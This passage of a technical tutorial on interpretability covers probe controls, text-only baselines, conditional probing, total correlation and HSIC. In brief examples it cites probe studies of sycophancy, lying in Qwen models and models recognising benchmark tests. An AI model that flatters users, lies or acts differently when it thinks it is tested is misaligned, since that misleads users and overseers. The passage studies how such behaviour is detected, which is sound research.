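However, a control can target a particular confound. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers copy it into a run without that reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks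 any other link between activations and labels. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5-7B. In the running example, shuffling $c$ among examples with the same $s$ raises the control AUROC to 0.90, which lowers the least-squares probe's selectivity from 0.47 to 0.07.

### The same text without the model

A text-only baseline tests whether the labels are predictable without the language model. The usual choice is a bag-of-words classifier with TF-IDF weighting, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to those that occur in many texts. A probe on the input embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer) tests whether the model's later processing adds anything.

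*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares a probe that sorts texts into ten emotions with bag-of-words and input-embedding baselines. At layer 11, the probe's accuracy was 63.6%, against 54.6% for bag-of-words and 54.5% for the input embeddings. Since guessing gives 10%, word choice alone can account for over 80% of the probe's advantage over chance. Training on shuffled labels gave 10.6%, which makes an error such as test data leaking into training less likely but doesn't rule out that the probe relies on word choice. The gap was smaller still for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), bag-of-words classifiers had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, and the activation probes were only 0.01 to 0.08 higher.

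A weak baseline makes a probe look better than it is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a bag-of-words classifier's score rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with all of them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) subtracted the strongest of several baselines from the probe's score, including text classifiers that also use question length and subject. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared several word-count classifiers and kept the best, which did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation data.

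Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score available from simple inputs the floor and the best score possible from the full input the ceiling. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's share of it is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg used fragments of the text, such as short runs of letters, to compute floors for several published probes. The table assumes a ceiling of 1, which can only lower a positive share. Scores for places are $R^2$ (the proportion of variance explained), and the other scores are accuracies.

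| What the probe predicts | Text alone | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's gender, from a conversation | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Location of New York City places | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The evidence is strongest for the truth probe, because wording learned from number comparisons is useless for judging Spanish translations. The gender probe adds little to its floor, and its score is within the floor's margin of error. But the conversations came from models playing users with a given attribute, so the text was bound to reveal that attribute. Garg concludes that the result neither establishes nor rules out an internal representation of the user.

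Misleading wording is a harder test for a text-only baseline. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs processing beyond a lookup, and whether it changes an external system. They then wrote 220 requests with wording that suggests a wrong answer to one of these questions. For example, one request names a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a live inventory check, but the request already contains the number it asks for. The table shows how often each method got all three answers right, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

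| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Bag-of-words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probes' lead over the best baseline grew from 8 to 22 percentage points, so they use something that these baselines miss. The probes also lost 34 points, which suggests that they partly rely on the same cues. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because a language model wrote the requests to contain misleading surface cues. Requests that mislead the probed model in some other way might hurt the probes more than they hurt the word-count baselines.

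### How far word-level features go in BiasBios

Researchers often use the BiasBios dataset to test whether a method can free a classifier from a confound. SHIFT, which uses sparse autoencoders, is one such method. Its developers trained a probe on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The probe was 63% accurate on balanced test data, compared with 93% for a probe trained on balanced data. A person then inspected the features that most influenced the first probe and removed those related to gender. Removing 55 features raised its accuracy to 88.5%, and training the probe further raised it to 93%.

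Removing only the features from the embedding layer achieves much of this gain. Ten of the 55 features came from that layer, where an activation depends only on the token itself. Removing those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, meaning the combination of gender and occupation with the lowest accuracy. Removing the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% on the worst group. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training biographies is even simpler. A layer 1 probe trained on the remaining text reached 93.7% overall and 89.2% on the worst group, although the same method gave only 86.5% overall at layer 4, where SHIFT's probe was. With another model, a probe on averaged token embeddings alone reached 92.7%.

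SHIFT may still work on harder problems, but BiasBios is a poor test of that, because a method could succeed on it just by finding words like "she". The same caution applies to methods that erase gender from the activations of these biographies.

### Templates as confounds

Good transfer to new subjects can also mislead if the confound transfers with the concept. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe to separate honest answers from lies about geography in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on science and history, as did probes trained on either of those subjects and tested on the others. But all the lies came from prompts that proposed a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. A predictor that only checked for the game would also score 1.000 in every test. The results rule out a probe that relies on memorised facts about geography, but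 the probe could still be detecting the template, as Nyoma acknowledges. When both the model family and the way of eliciting lies changed, the mean AUROC was 0.821. This is better evidence for something beyond one template, though both formats still prompt the model to lie.

Controlling for one property of the template can leave others in place. In the study of whether models recognise tests, Devbunova matched the lengths of benchmark questions and user requests, which originally had medians of 248 and 113 characters. This had almost no effect on the probe, and neither did rewriting requests in a formal tone. Length and tone therefore did not explain the probe's results, but it was still detecting the benchmark format.

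### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's can hide what the activation adds. Suppose an activation reveals the part of speech only for ambiguous words. Word identity alone will have a higher accuracy, because most words are unambiguous, even though the activation contains exactly what word identity lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline information to both predictors:

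$$\text{gain} = \text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

Here $B$ is the baseline, $h$ is the activation, and the zero vector takes the activation's place in the second probe. If performance is the negative log loss, the gain estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to c \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(c \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(c \mid B, h)$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average log loss that any probe in a chosen family $\mathcal V$ can achieve. The restriction to a family matters because an activation can't contain more information about a label than the text it came from. It can only make that information easier for a simple probe to use.

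On ELMo, subtracting the word embeddings' score left 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which reduced the drop between layers from 0.04 bits to 0.02. About half of the apparent loss was therefore information that the word embeddings already supplied.

A test for a confound should include the confound's label in $B$. In the running example, $s$ alone has an AUROC of 0.90. Adding the concept's coordinate $a$ raises this to 0.98, while adding $b$ leaves it unchanged, because $b$ is only a noisy copy of $s$. The raw AUROCs of $a$ and $b$ differ by 0.02, but their conditional gains are 0.08 and zero.

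This works only if the confound's labels are accurate. Suppose the recorded value of $s$ is wrong on a random 10% of examples. Its AUROC for the concept falls to 0.82, and adding $b$ raises it to 0.90 because $b$ helps correct the errors. This gain of 0.08 is as large as the genuine gain from $a$, although $b$ carries no information about the concept beyond what the true confound provides.

The gain also depends on the headroom, which is how much the simpler predictors leave unexplained. Garg took small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for the total precision of those studies. On a new mix of data, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The probe still recovered about 95% of the headroom, so the smaller gain does not by itself indicate a worse representation.

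### Predicting activations from several features

None of these scores can be used to compare how much two different properties shape an activation. In *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe on the speech model wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phone, or speech sound, with 70.3%, averaged over classes. These figures don't show that speaker identity shapes the activations more, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes.

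Their encoding probe works in the opposite direction, predicting the activation from known features. For each short stretch of audio, the researchers recorded acoustic measurements, phone probabilities, speaker identity, grammatical features and a word vector. They fitted a ridge regression from all of these to the activation and measured the unexplained variance on held-out data:

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

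$SS_{\text{res}}$ is the squared error of the predictions and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total squared variation of the activations. Next they removed one group of features, refitted the regression and recorded how much $UV$ rose. When features are correlated, removing one raises $UV$ only slightly if the others can explain the same variation. For example, if grammatical category explains only variation that word identity already explains, removing it leaves $UV$ unchanged, however easy it is to decode.

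For the original wav2vec2, removing phones or acoustic measurements raised the unexplained variance ($UV$) more than removing speaker identity did, the opposite of what the decoding scores seemed to suggest. After the model was further trained to identify speakers, removing speaker identity from the top layers left almost all of the variance unexplained, while removing phones made hardly any difference. A linear probe could still decode phones from those layers better than the baseline, so a property can be decodable while accounting for very little of an activation's variance.

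Shen and colleagues also found that grammar and word vectors contributed separately in speech models and in the text model BERT. They take this as evidence against the view that grammar is decodable only because it correlates with words. However, static word vectors capture word identity imperfectly, so grammatical features may pick up some of the words' contribution, much as $b$ picked up some of the confound's when the confound's labels contained errors.

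Larger groups of features have an advantage too. Compressing the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the size of the acoustic group, left only about 57% of their contribution. Comparing the same features across models is therefore safer than ranking different features within one model. The regression also can't adjust for a confound it doesn't include.

### Gains without separation

An activation can pass all these comparisons without representing the concept and the confound separately. Choo and colleagues found cosine similarities between −0.03 and 0.02 for the weights of their three probes. They rightly don't treat these near-zero values as proof of independence. The probes read different layers, and random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's activations, would typically be about as close to perpendicular.

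A variation on the running example makes the problem exact. Let the activation have a single coordinate that adds the concept and the confound together:

$$x = c + s + \text{noise of variance } 1$$

The concept and the confound share a single direction, so moving the activation along it for one also moves it for the other. Even so, a probe on $x$ has an AUROC of 0.98, well above the 0.90 from the confound alone. Conditional probing also gives a gain of 0.08, the same as for a separate concept coordinate, because a probe given $s$ can subtract it from $x$ and recover $a$. In an encoding probe, removing either label raises the unexplained variance from 22% to 30%, so each seems to contribute separately. On conflict examples, however, $c$ and $s$ cancel, leaving only noise, and the probe on $x$ has an AUROC of 0.5.

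## Measuring shared information with total correlation

An activation that mixes the concept and the confound can do well on every predictive comparison, so some researchers instead measure dependence within the representation. Total correlation is the amount of information that several variables share. Researchers can compute it without labels for the coordinates of an activation, blocks of coordinates or the scores of several probes. The definition doesn't guarantee that parts which share no information each carry a separate property, though researchers hope they do.

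### Definition

The total correlation of variables $x_1, \dots, x_m$ is

$$\mathrm{TC} = E\left[\log \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_m)}{p(x_1)\cdots p(x_m)}\right] = \sum_j H(x_j) - H(x_1,\dots,x_m)$$

The first expression is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the variables' joint distribution is from the one they would have if they were independent. The second is the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Total correlation is zero exactly when the variables are independent. For two variables it equals their mutual information, so the concept and confound labels in the running example have a total correlation of 0.53 bits.

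For Gaussian variables, total correlation depends only on the correlation matrix $R$, as Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, show in a short proof:

$$\mathrm{TC} = -\tfrac12 \log \det R$$

With two variables and correlation $r$, the determinant is $1 - r^2$.

### Why independence is not separation

Suppose two bits come from separate fair coin tosses and a third is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the tosses differ and 0 when they match. Any two of the bits are independent, but together they determine the third. Each bit has an entropy of 1 bit and their joint entropy is 2 bits, so their total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Jayabahu's game has the same structure if all combinations of role and secret bit are equally common. The secret bit, the user's role and the prescribed answer are then independent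 in pairs, but the role and answer together determine the secret bit, so checking each pair separately would miss the dependence.

Conversely, a total correlation of zero doesn't mean that each coordinate carries one factor. Take two independent Gaussian factors $f_1$ and $f_2$ with equal variance and rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{f_1-f_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The new coordinates are jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated, so they are independent, but each has a correlation of 0.71 in absolute value with both factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this result. For any independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible transformations mix every factor into every coordinate and leave the joint distribution unchanged. We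 therefore can't tell from the coordinates alone whether they separate the factors, unless we assume something more about the data or the model.

A simple rotation is easier to detect when the factors are far from Gaussian. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are independent ±1 labels, $u$ and $v$ each take three values and have an entropy of 1.5 bits. Their joint entropy is 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit. They share information because $v$ must be 0 whenever $u$ is at either extreme.

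Conversely, confounds can raise total correlation even when a representation separates the factors perfectly. For example, if two Gaussian factors have a correlation of 0.8 and each is encoded without noise in its own coordinate, the total correlation is 0.74 bits. This dependence comes from the data, so the same representation would score zero on test data in which the factors are independent.

| Variables | Total correlation | Gaussian formula | One factor per coordinate? |
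|---|---|---|---|
| Two coin tosses and their exclusive-or | 1 bit | 0 | No |
| Two independent Gaussians, rotated | 0 | 0 | No |
| Two independent ±1 labels, rotated | 1 bit | 0 | No |
| Two Gaussians with correlation 0.8 | 0.74 bits | 0.74 bits | Yes |
| Two ±1 labels with correlation 0.8 | 0.53 bits | 0.74 bits | Yes |

### Estimating total correlation

The simplest estimate applies the Gaussian formula to the sample correlation matrix. If the data isn't Gaussian, the estimate can be too low or too high, as the table shows. It also needs far more examples than coordinates. With fewer examples than coordinates, as in Klein's experiments with 2,000 texts and 3,584 coordinates, the determinant is zero and the estimate is infinite. Even with 10,000 examples of 3,584 independent Gaussian coordinates, chance correlations would produce an estimate of about 530 bits when the true value is zero,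 compared with 0.003 bits for 10 coordinates.

Nearest-neighbour methods don't assume a Gaussian distribution. They estimate entropy from distances, since points in a low-entropy distribution lie close together. For $N$ points in $d$ dimensions,

$$\hat H = \frac{d}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \epsilon_n + \text{constant}$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is twice the distance from point $n$ to its $k$th nearest neighbour. Total correlation is then the sum of the separate estimates minus the joint one. The method assumes that the density barely changes between a point and its neighbour, which is unrealistic in thousands of dimensions. Among a million points from a standard Gaussian in 3,584 dimensions, a typical point's nearest neighbour is still about 95% as far away as an average point.

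Exact zeros, which are common in sparse autoencoder features, cause a further problem because they make the usual entropy of a continuous variable undefined. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) extended the entropy form of total correlation to such features in *Rectified LpJEPA*, but they considered it intractable to estimate in high dimensions and used HSIC, a kernel measure, instead.

Another option is to train a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes real activations from shuffled ones. Shuffling takes each coordinate from a different random example, which preserves the coordinates' separate distributions but breaks the dependence between them. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) applies this method to the codes of an image generator. If $D(x)$ is the classifier's probability that $x$ is real, then

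$$\mathrm{TC} \approx E\left[\log\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}\right]$$

with the average taken over real examples. For the best possible classifier this is exact, because $D/(1-D)$ equals the ratio in the definition. A weaker classifier can miss some of the dependence, while one that memorises its examples can report too much. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, rejected this estimate for their own comparisons because it had consistently been too low in earlier tests.

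*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) shows that, even with better classifiers, a reliable lower bound on mutual information can grow only with the logarithm of the sample size unless we make assumptions about the distribution. A sample of $n$ examples with no repeats looks much the same whether there are infinitely many possible values or only somewhat more than $n^2$, and a variable with that few values can't carry much information. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) similarly shows that with $n$ examples from each of two distributions, such as real and shuffled activations, a high-confidence lower bound on their divergence can't reliably exceed $\log n$. A million examples can therefore certify at most about 20 bits, and certifying 100 bits would take around $10^{30}$ examples. Assuming that the data is Gaussian avoids this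 limit but risks the errors in the table.

Total correlation is hard to estimate mainly because it depends on the joint entropy, but some models make predictions from which the joint entropy of their outputs can be estimated. Diffusion language models, for example, can predict several tokens at once. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (2026) describes a way to estimate the total correlation of a block of these tokens. The procedure reveals the tokens one at a time in random order and adds up the entropies of the model's successive predictions. This sum is an unbiased estimate of the joint entropy if the predictions are consistent with a single joint distribution. An ordinary language model doesn't make such predictions for its own activations.

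Dependence is much easier to measure between a few numbers, such as the scores of two probes, than between the subspaces the probes read. But processing two parts of an activation separately can reduce the information they share, never increase it. Two probes can therefore have independent scores even if the subspaces they read are strongly dependent.

### Sampled codes and mean codes

Researchers working on disentangled representations first used total correlation as a training penalty for variational autoencoders. In these networks, an encoder compresses an image into a short vector called a code, and a decoder reconstructs the image from it. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of the code. During training, the decoder receives a random sample from the Gaussian with that mean and variance, but afterwards researchers usually use the mean as the representation.

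*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) shows that the standard training objective includes the total correlation of the sampled codes as a term, and proposes giving this term more weight. In its experiments, lower total correlation was associated with better disentanglement.

Locatello and colleagues tested this method and five others by training more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets. Each code had 10 coordinates, few enough to make the Gaussian formula practical. As the penalties grew stronger, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell, but that of the mean codes generally rose. The only exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlations between the coordinates of the mean codes.

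Even that exception is doubtful, because the Gaussian formula gives a low score to any method that removes correlations. When Locatello and colleagues used the average mutual information between coordinates instead, DIP-VAE-I's score rose as the penalty increased. Cheng and colleagues plotted pairs of DIP-VAE-I's coordinates that were almost uncorrelated and found them clearly dependent.

Cheng and colleagues also proved that low total correlation in sampled codes places no limit on total correlation in mean codes. Suppose the mean codes are Gaussian, and the encoder adds independent Gaussian noise to each coordinate, with a variance between two fixed positive values. The total correlation of the sampled codes then stays below a bound that depends only on those two values and the number of coordinates. But the correlations between the mean codes can still approach 1, which makes the total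 correlation of the mean codes grow without limit.

In their two-coordinate example, the mean codes have variances of 1 and 0.01 and a covariance of 0.1, so their correlation is 1 and their total correlation is infinite. The encoder then adds noise of variance 0.01 to the first coordinate and 1 to the second. Both sampled coordinates have a variance of 1.01, so the correlation falls to 0.1/1.01 = 0.099 and the total correlation to 0.007 bits. The noise in the second coordinate is much larger than the signal, but the mean codes still contain the full signal.

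The reverse inference is safer. If the noise has the same variance for every input, adding it independently to each coordinate can't increase total correlation, so if the mean codes have low total correlation, the sampled codes do too.

Cheng and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap by also penalising the encoder's noise, but this didn't always give each factor its own coordinate. On images of coloured 3D objects, the model split hue between two nearly independent coordinates. These were the best predictors of hue, but they explained only 23% and 17% of its variance, and the correlation between them was 0.02. A single coordinate explained 97% of the variance in orientation. Total correlation doesn't distinguish these cases, which is why some disentanglement scores compare the codes with known factors.

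Language models don't normally sample their activations this way, but a researcher who adds noise to activations to stabilise an estimate can create the same gap. The noise lowers the estimated total correlation, while the activations the model uses remain as dependent as before.

### Splitting activations without labels

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, used a related idea to divide a language model's activations into subspaces. Their method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), learns an orthogonal matrix $R$ that rotates the activation, and cuts the result into blocks of coordinates. Within each block $s$, it finds the nearest neighbour $n^*$ of every activation $n$, then adjusts $R$ to reduce the average distance:

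$$\min_R \frac{1}{N}\sum_s\sum_n \left\lVert (Rh_n)^{(s)} - (Rh_{n^*})^{(s)} \right\rVert$$

The motivation is that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a". If a block holds only the previous token, its activations lie near a set of lines, one for each possible token, so neighbouring activations are close together. If the block mixes the previous token with something unrelated, such as the topic, its activations spread over combinations of the two, so neighbours are farther apart.

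A rotation leaves the joint entropy unchanged, so any rotation that lowers the sum of the blocks' entropies lowers their total correlation by the same amount. NDM uses neighbour distances as a substitute for the blocks' entropies and never has to estimate the joint entropy. Huang and Hahn call this total-correlation interpretation heuristic. The nearest-neighbour entropy formula takes the logarithm of each distance and weights it by the block's dimension, whereas NDM uses plain, unweighted distances. Huang and Hahn tried including the logarithm and found that it didn't help.

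NDM can't resolve the case of the two rotated Gaussians because every rotation gives the same distances. It relies on activations having some non-Gaussian structure, such as mutually exclusive features. To set the block sizes, it starts with small, equal blocks and merges pairs whose estimated mutual information is high relative to their dimensions. Because it checks only pairs, it could leave three blocks separate even if they were related like the two coin tosses and their exclusive-or.

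Huang and Hahn first tested NDM on a toy network that compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature active in each group at a time. NDM found two six-dimensional subspaces that matched the groups almost perfectly. With 160 or 400 features, the match was close but imperfect.

The GPT-2 Small evaluation used five tests based on earlier findings about what information the model uses at particular points, such as the previous token or the subject's name. Each test replaced the activation in one subspace at a time with its value from a prompt in which that information was different, and measured the effect on the model's output. One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Changing the starting year in one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability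 of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points, while the next largest effect was 5.4 points.

The Gini coefficient summarises this concentration. It is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and approaches 1 if a single subspace accounts for the whole effect. A very large subspace could produce a high coefficient just by containing everything, so Huang and Hahn also computed the coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension or variance. The table gives averages over the five tests.

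| Subspaces from | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Principal components | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

NDM barely beats the clusters of sparse-autoencoder features on the raw effect. It does better at concentrating the information in subspaces that are small or have low variance, as a method for isolating a property should. Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings using these same tests, so NDM's score of 0.71 is somewhat inflated. But 22 of the 24 settings scored above 0.56, the best overall result for the clusters. With the same settings, learning the subspaces from OpenWebText instead of MiniPile reduced the score from 0.71 to 0.61.

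Huang and Hahn also examined which inputs produced similar activations within each subspace. At one layer of GPT-2 Small, different subspaces followed the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. Two of the 11 had no clear interpretation. Another subspace indicated whether a relatively rare token was a repeat, but for other tokens it followed the token itself. A single split of the whole space may not suit a subspace whose role depends on the input. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead models the activation space as many local regions, each with its own low-dimensional directions of variation.

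The tests on larger models come closer to separating a concept from a confound, because two sources of information support different answers. A typical prompt contains the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by the unfinished sentence "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the copied answer about 60% of the time.

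Huang and Hahn used activations from a prompt with an invented name throughout to disrupt recall, and from a prompt where only the first mention of the name was invented to disrupt copying. In Qwen, a 256-dimensional subspace affected only recall, and a 64-dimensional one affected only copying. Replacing the recall subspace with activations from the first kind of prompt made the model copy every time, while activations from the second kind left its answers unchanged. Gemma-2-2B also had subspaces that strongly affected one process but hardly affected the other. When subspaces came from random rotations or principal components, those that affected one process tended to affect both. Huang and Hahn point out that the subspaces they found don't necessarily contain the knowledge itself, since they may hold other information needed to retrieve it.

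Minimising total correlation can work against separating a concept from a correlated confound. If the two properties are in different blocks, the information they share adds to the total correlation between blocks, and putting them in the same block removes that contribution. In the running example, separate blocks for the concept and the confound would share up to 0.53 bits, while a single block for both would share nothing with the rest of the activation. Similarly, Huang and Hahn avoided testing NDM on attributes such as a city's country and continent because they thought the model might not separate them and NDM might merge them anyway.

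The blocks may also be too large to isolate a concept. The smallest have 32 dimensions, and Huang and Hahn think a property with few values, such as sentiment, probably takes up much less space, in which case its block would also contain other properties. Text in which the concept and the confound are independent would remove the incentive to combine them, but selecting that text requires labels for both, which NDM otherwise doesn't need.

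## Measuring dependence with kernels

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) can detect nonlinear dependence using only covariances, which are much easier to estimate than the joint entropy that total correlation requires. It can test whether a probe's score depends on the confound, or whether two parts of an activation depend on each other.

### From covariance to HSIC

In the earlier example, $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $y = x^2$. The covariance between $x$ and $y$ is zero, but the covariance between $x^2$ and $y$ is 2/9. *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (Greenfeld and Shalit, 2020) explains that two variables are independent exactly when every bounded continuous function of one has zero covariance with every bounded continuous function of the other. Nobody can check every pair of functions, so HSIC uses kernels to cover a large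 family of them at once.

A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures how similar two values are. It equals the inner product of two feature vectors, $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$. If $\psi(y)$ is the feature vector for $y$, the cross-covariance operator is

$$C = E\left[(\phi(x)-E\phi(x))\,(\psi(y)-E\psi(y))^\top\right]$$

When there are finitely many features, $C$ is just a matrix containing the covariance of every feature of $x$ with every feature of $y$. HSIC is its squared norm, the sum of the squared entries:

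$$\mathrm{HSIC}(x,y) = \lVert C\rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j}\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi_i(x),\psi_j(y)\right)^2$$

In the example, suppose the features of $x$ are $x$ and $x^2$, and the only feature of $y$ is $y$. The two covariances are 0 and 2/9, so HSIC is 4/81, or about 0.049.

These features would miss other kinds of dependence. The Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x') = \exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\gamma^2)$, corresponds to infinitely many features and makes HSIC zero exactly at independence. The bandwidth $\gamma$ sets how close two values must be to count as similar. We never have to compute the features, because HSIC depends only on the kernels $k$ for $x$ and $l$ for $y$:

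$$\mathrm{HSIC} = E\left[\bar k(x,x')\,l(y,y')\right], \qquad \bar k(x,x') = k(x,x') - m(x) - m(x') + E[m(x)]$$

Here $(x',y')$ is an independent copy of $(x,y)$, and $m(x)$ is the average similarity between $x$ and a randomly drawn value.

### Estimating it from examples

For $n$ pairs of values, let $K$ and $L$ be the $n \times n$ matrices of kernel values between examples. The matrix $H = I - \frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ subtracts the mean. The simplest estimate is

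$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_b = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

With Gaussian kernels of bandwidth 1 and one example at each value of $x$, the matrices for $y=x^2$ are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.61&0.14\\0.61&1&0.61\\0.14&0.61&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad HLH = 0.087\begin{pmatrix}1&-2&1\\-2&4&-2\\1&-2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The trace is the sum of the products of matching entries, which is 0.124. Dividing by 9 gives an HSIC of 0.0138. This is also the exact population value, because the three examples cover the whole distribution in the right proportions.

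In general the estimate is biased upwards when the variables are independent, because each example is perfectly similar to itself. With Gaussian kernels, its average under independence is

$$\frac{n-1}{n^2}\left(1-E[k(x,x')]\right)\left(1-E[l(y,y')]\right)$$

If $y$ kept the same distribution but were independent of $x$, the estimate from five random examples would be 0.010 on average, not far below the true value of 0.0138 for $y=x^2$. With 100 examples, the average would be 0.0006. Greenfeld and Shalit divide by $(n-1)^2$ instead of $n^2$, which makes little difference in large samples and doesn't remove the bias.

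An unbiased estimator sets the diagonals of $K$ and $L$ to zero, giving $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and corrects for the missing entries. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*, give it as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

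The unbiased estimator of HSIC needs at least four examples and can be negative when the true value is near zero. With $n$ examples, its random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ when the variables are dependent, and faster, as $1/n$, when they are independent.

HSIC has no natural scale, so researchers often normalise it:

$$\mathrm{nHSIC}(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(x,y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(x,x)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(y,y)}}$$

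With linear kernels and single-number variables, the normalised estimate is the squared correlation. But normalising the biased estimate doesn't correct its bias. If the bandwidth is so small that every example resembles only itself, both $K$ and $L$ are identity matrices and the normalised estimate is 1 for any data.

A permutation test does not need a scale. It repeatedly shuffles the $y$ values among the examples, recomputes HSIC each time, and counts how often the result is at least as high as the original. *Adaptive Test of Independence Based on HSIC Measures* (Albert, Laurent and colleagues, 2019) proves that the false-positive rate stays at or below the chosen level for any sample size and any number of shuffles, provided the original ordering is included among the shuffled ones.

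A test that controls false positives can still miss real dependence. With only the three examples above, every shuffle gives an HSIC at least as high as the original, so the p-value is 1 even though $x$ determines $y$. With ten copies of each example, HSIC is still 0.0138, but only 0.5% of shuffles reach it. Failing to reject independence may therefore mean that the sample is too small.

### When the kernel misses the dependence

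The bandwidth matters as much as the sample size. In the example, the normalised HSIC between $x$ and $x^2$ is 0.63 when the bandwidth for $x$ is 0.5, 0.26 when it is 1, and 0.01 when it is 5. The value falls because a wide Gaussian kernel behaves almost like a linear one, and a linear kernel detects only correlation. All three values are above zero, as the theory guarantees, but 0.01 would be hard to tell from chance in a small sample.

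The usual width for a Gaussian kernel is the median distance between examples. This suits data that varies on a single scale, but the dependence may lie in much finer detail. In an extreme example from Xu and colleagues, two independent Gaussian variables become dependent when the fifteenth decimal place of one is copied into the other. A Gaussian kernel on the raw values would need an impractically large number of examples to detect this, while a feature that extracts that digit would make the dependence obvious.

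Albert and colleagues combine tests at several bandwidths rather than relying on one. Xu and colleagues instead learn the kernel, by passing the data through a neural network before applying a Gaussian kernel. They train the network on one part of the data to maximise HSIC divided by its standard deviation, and run the permutation test on the rest. They divide by the standard deviation because maximising HSIC alone could pick a kernel that increases the noise as much as the signal. Their learned kernels generally detected dependence with fewer test examples than the alternatives, including kernels with an optimised bandwidth but no network. On small data sets, though, methods that used every example for the test sometimes did better.

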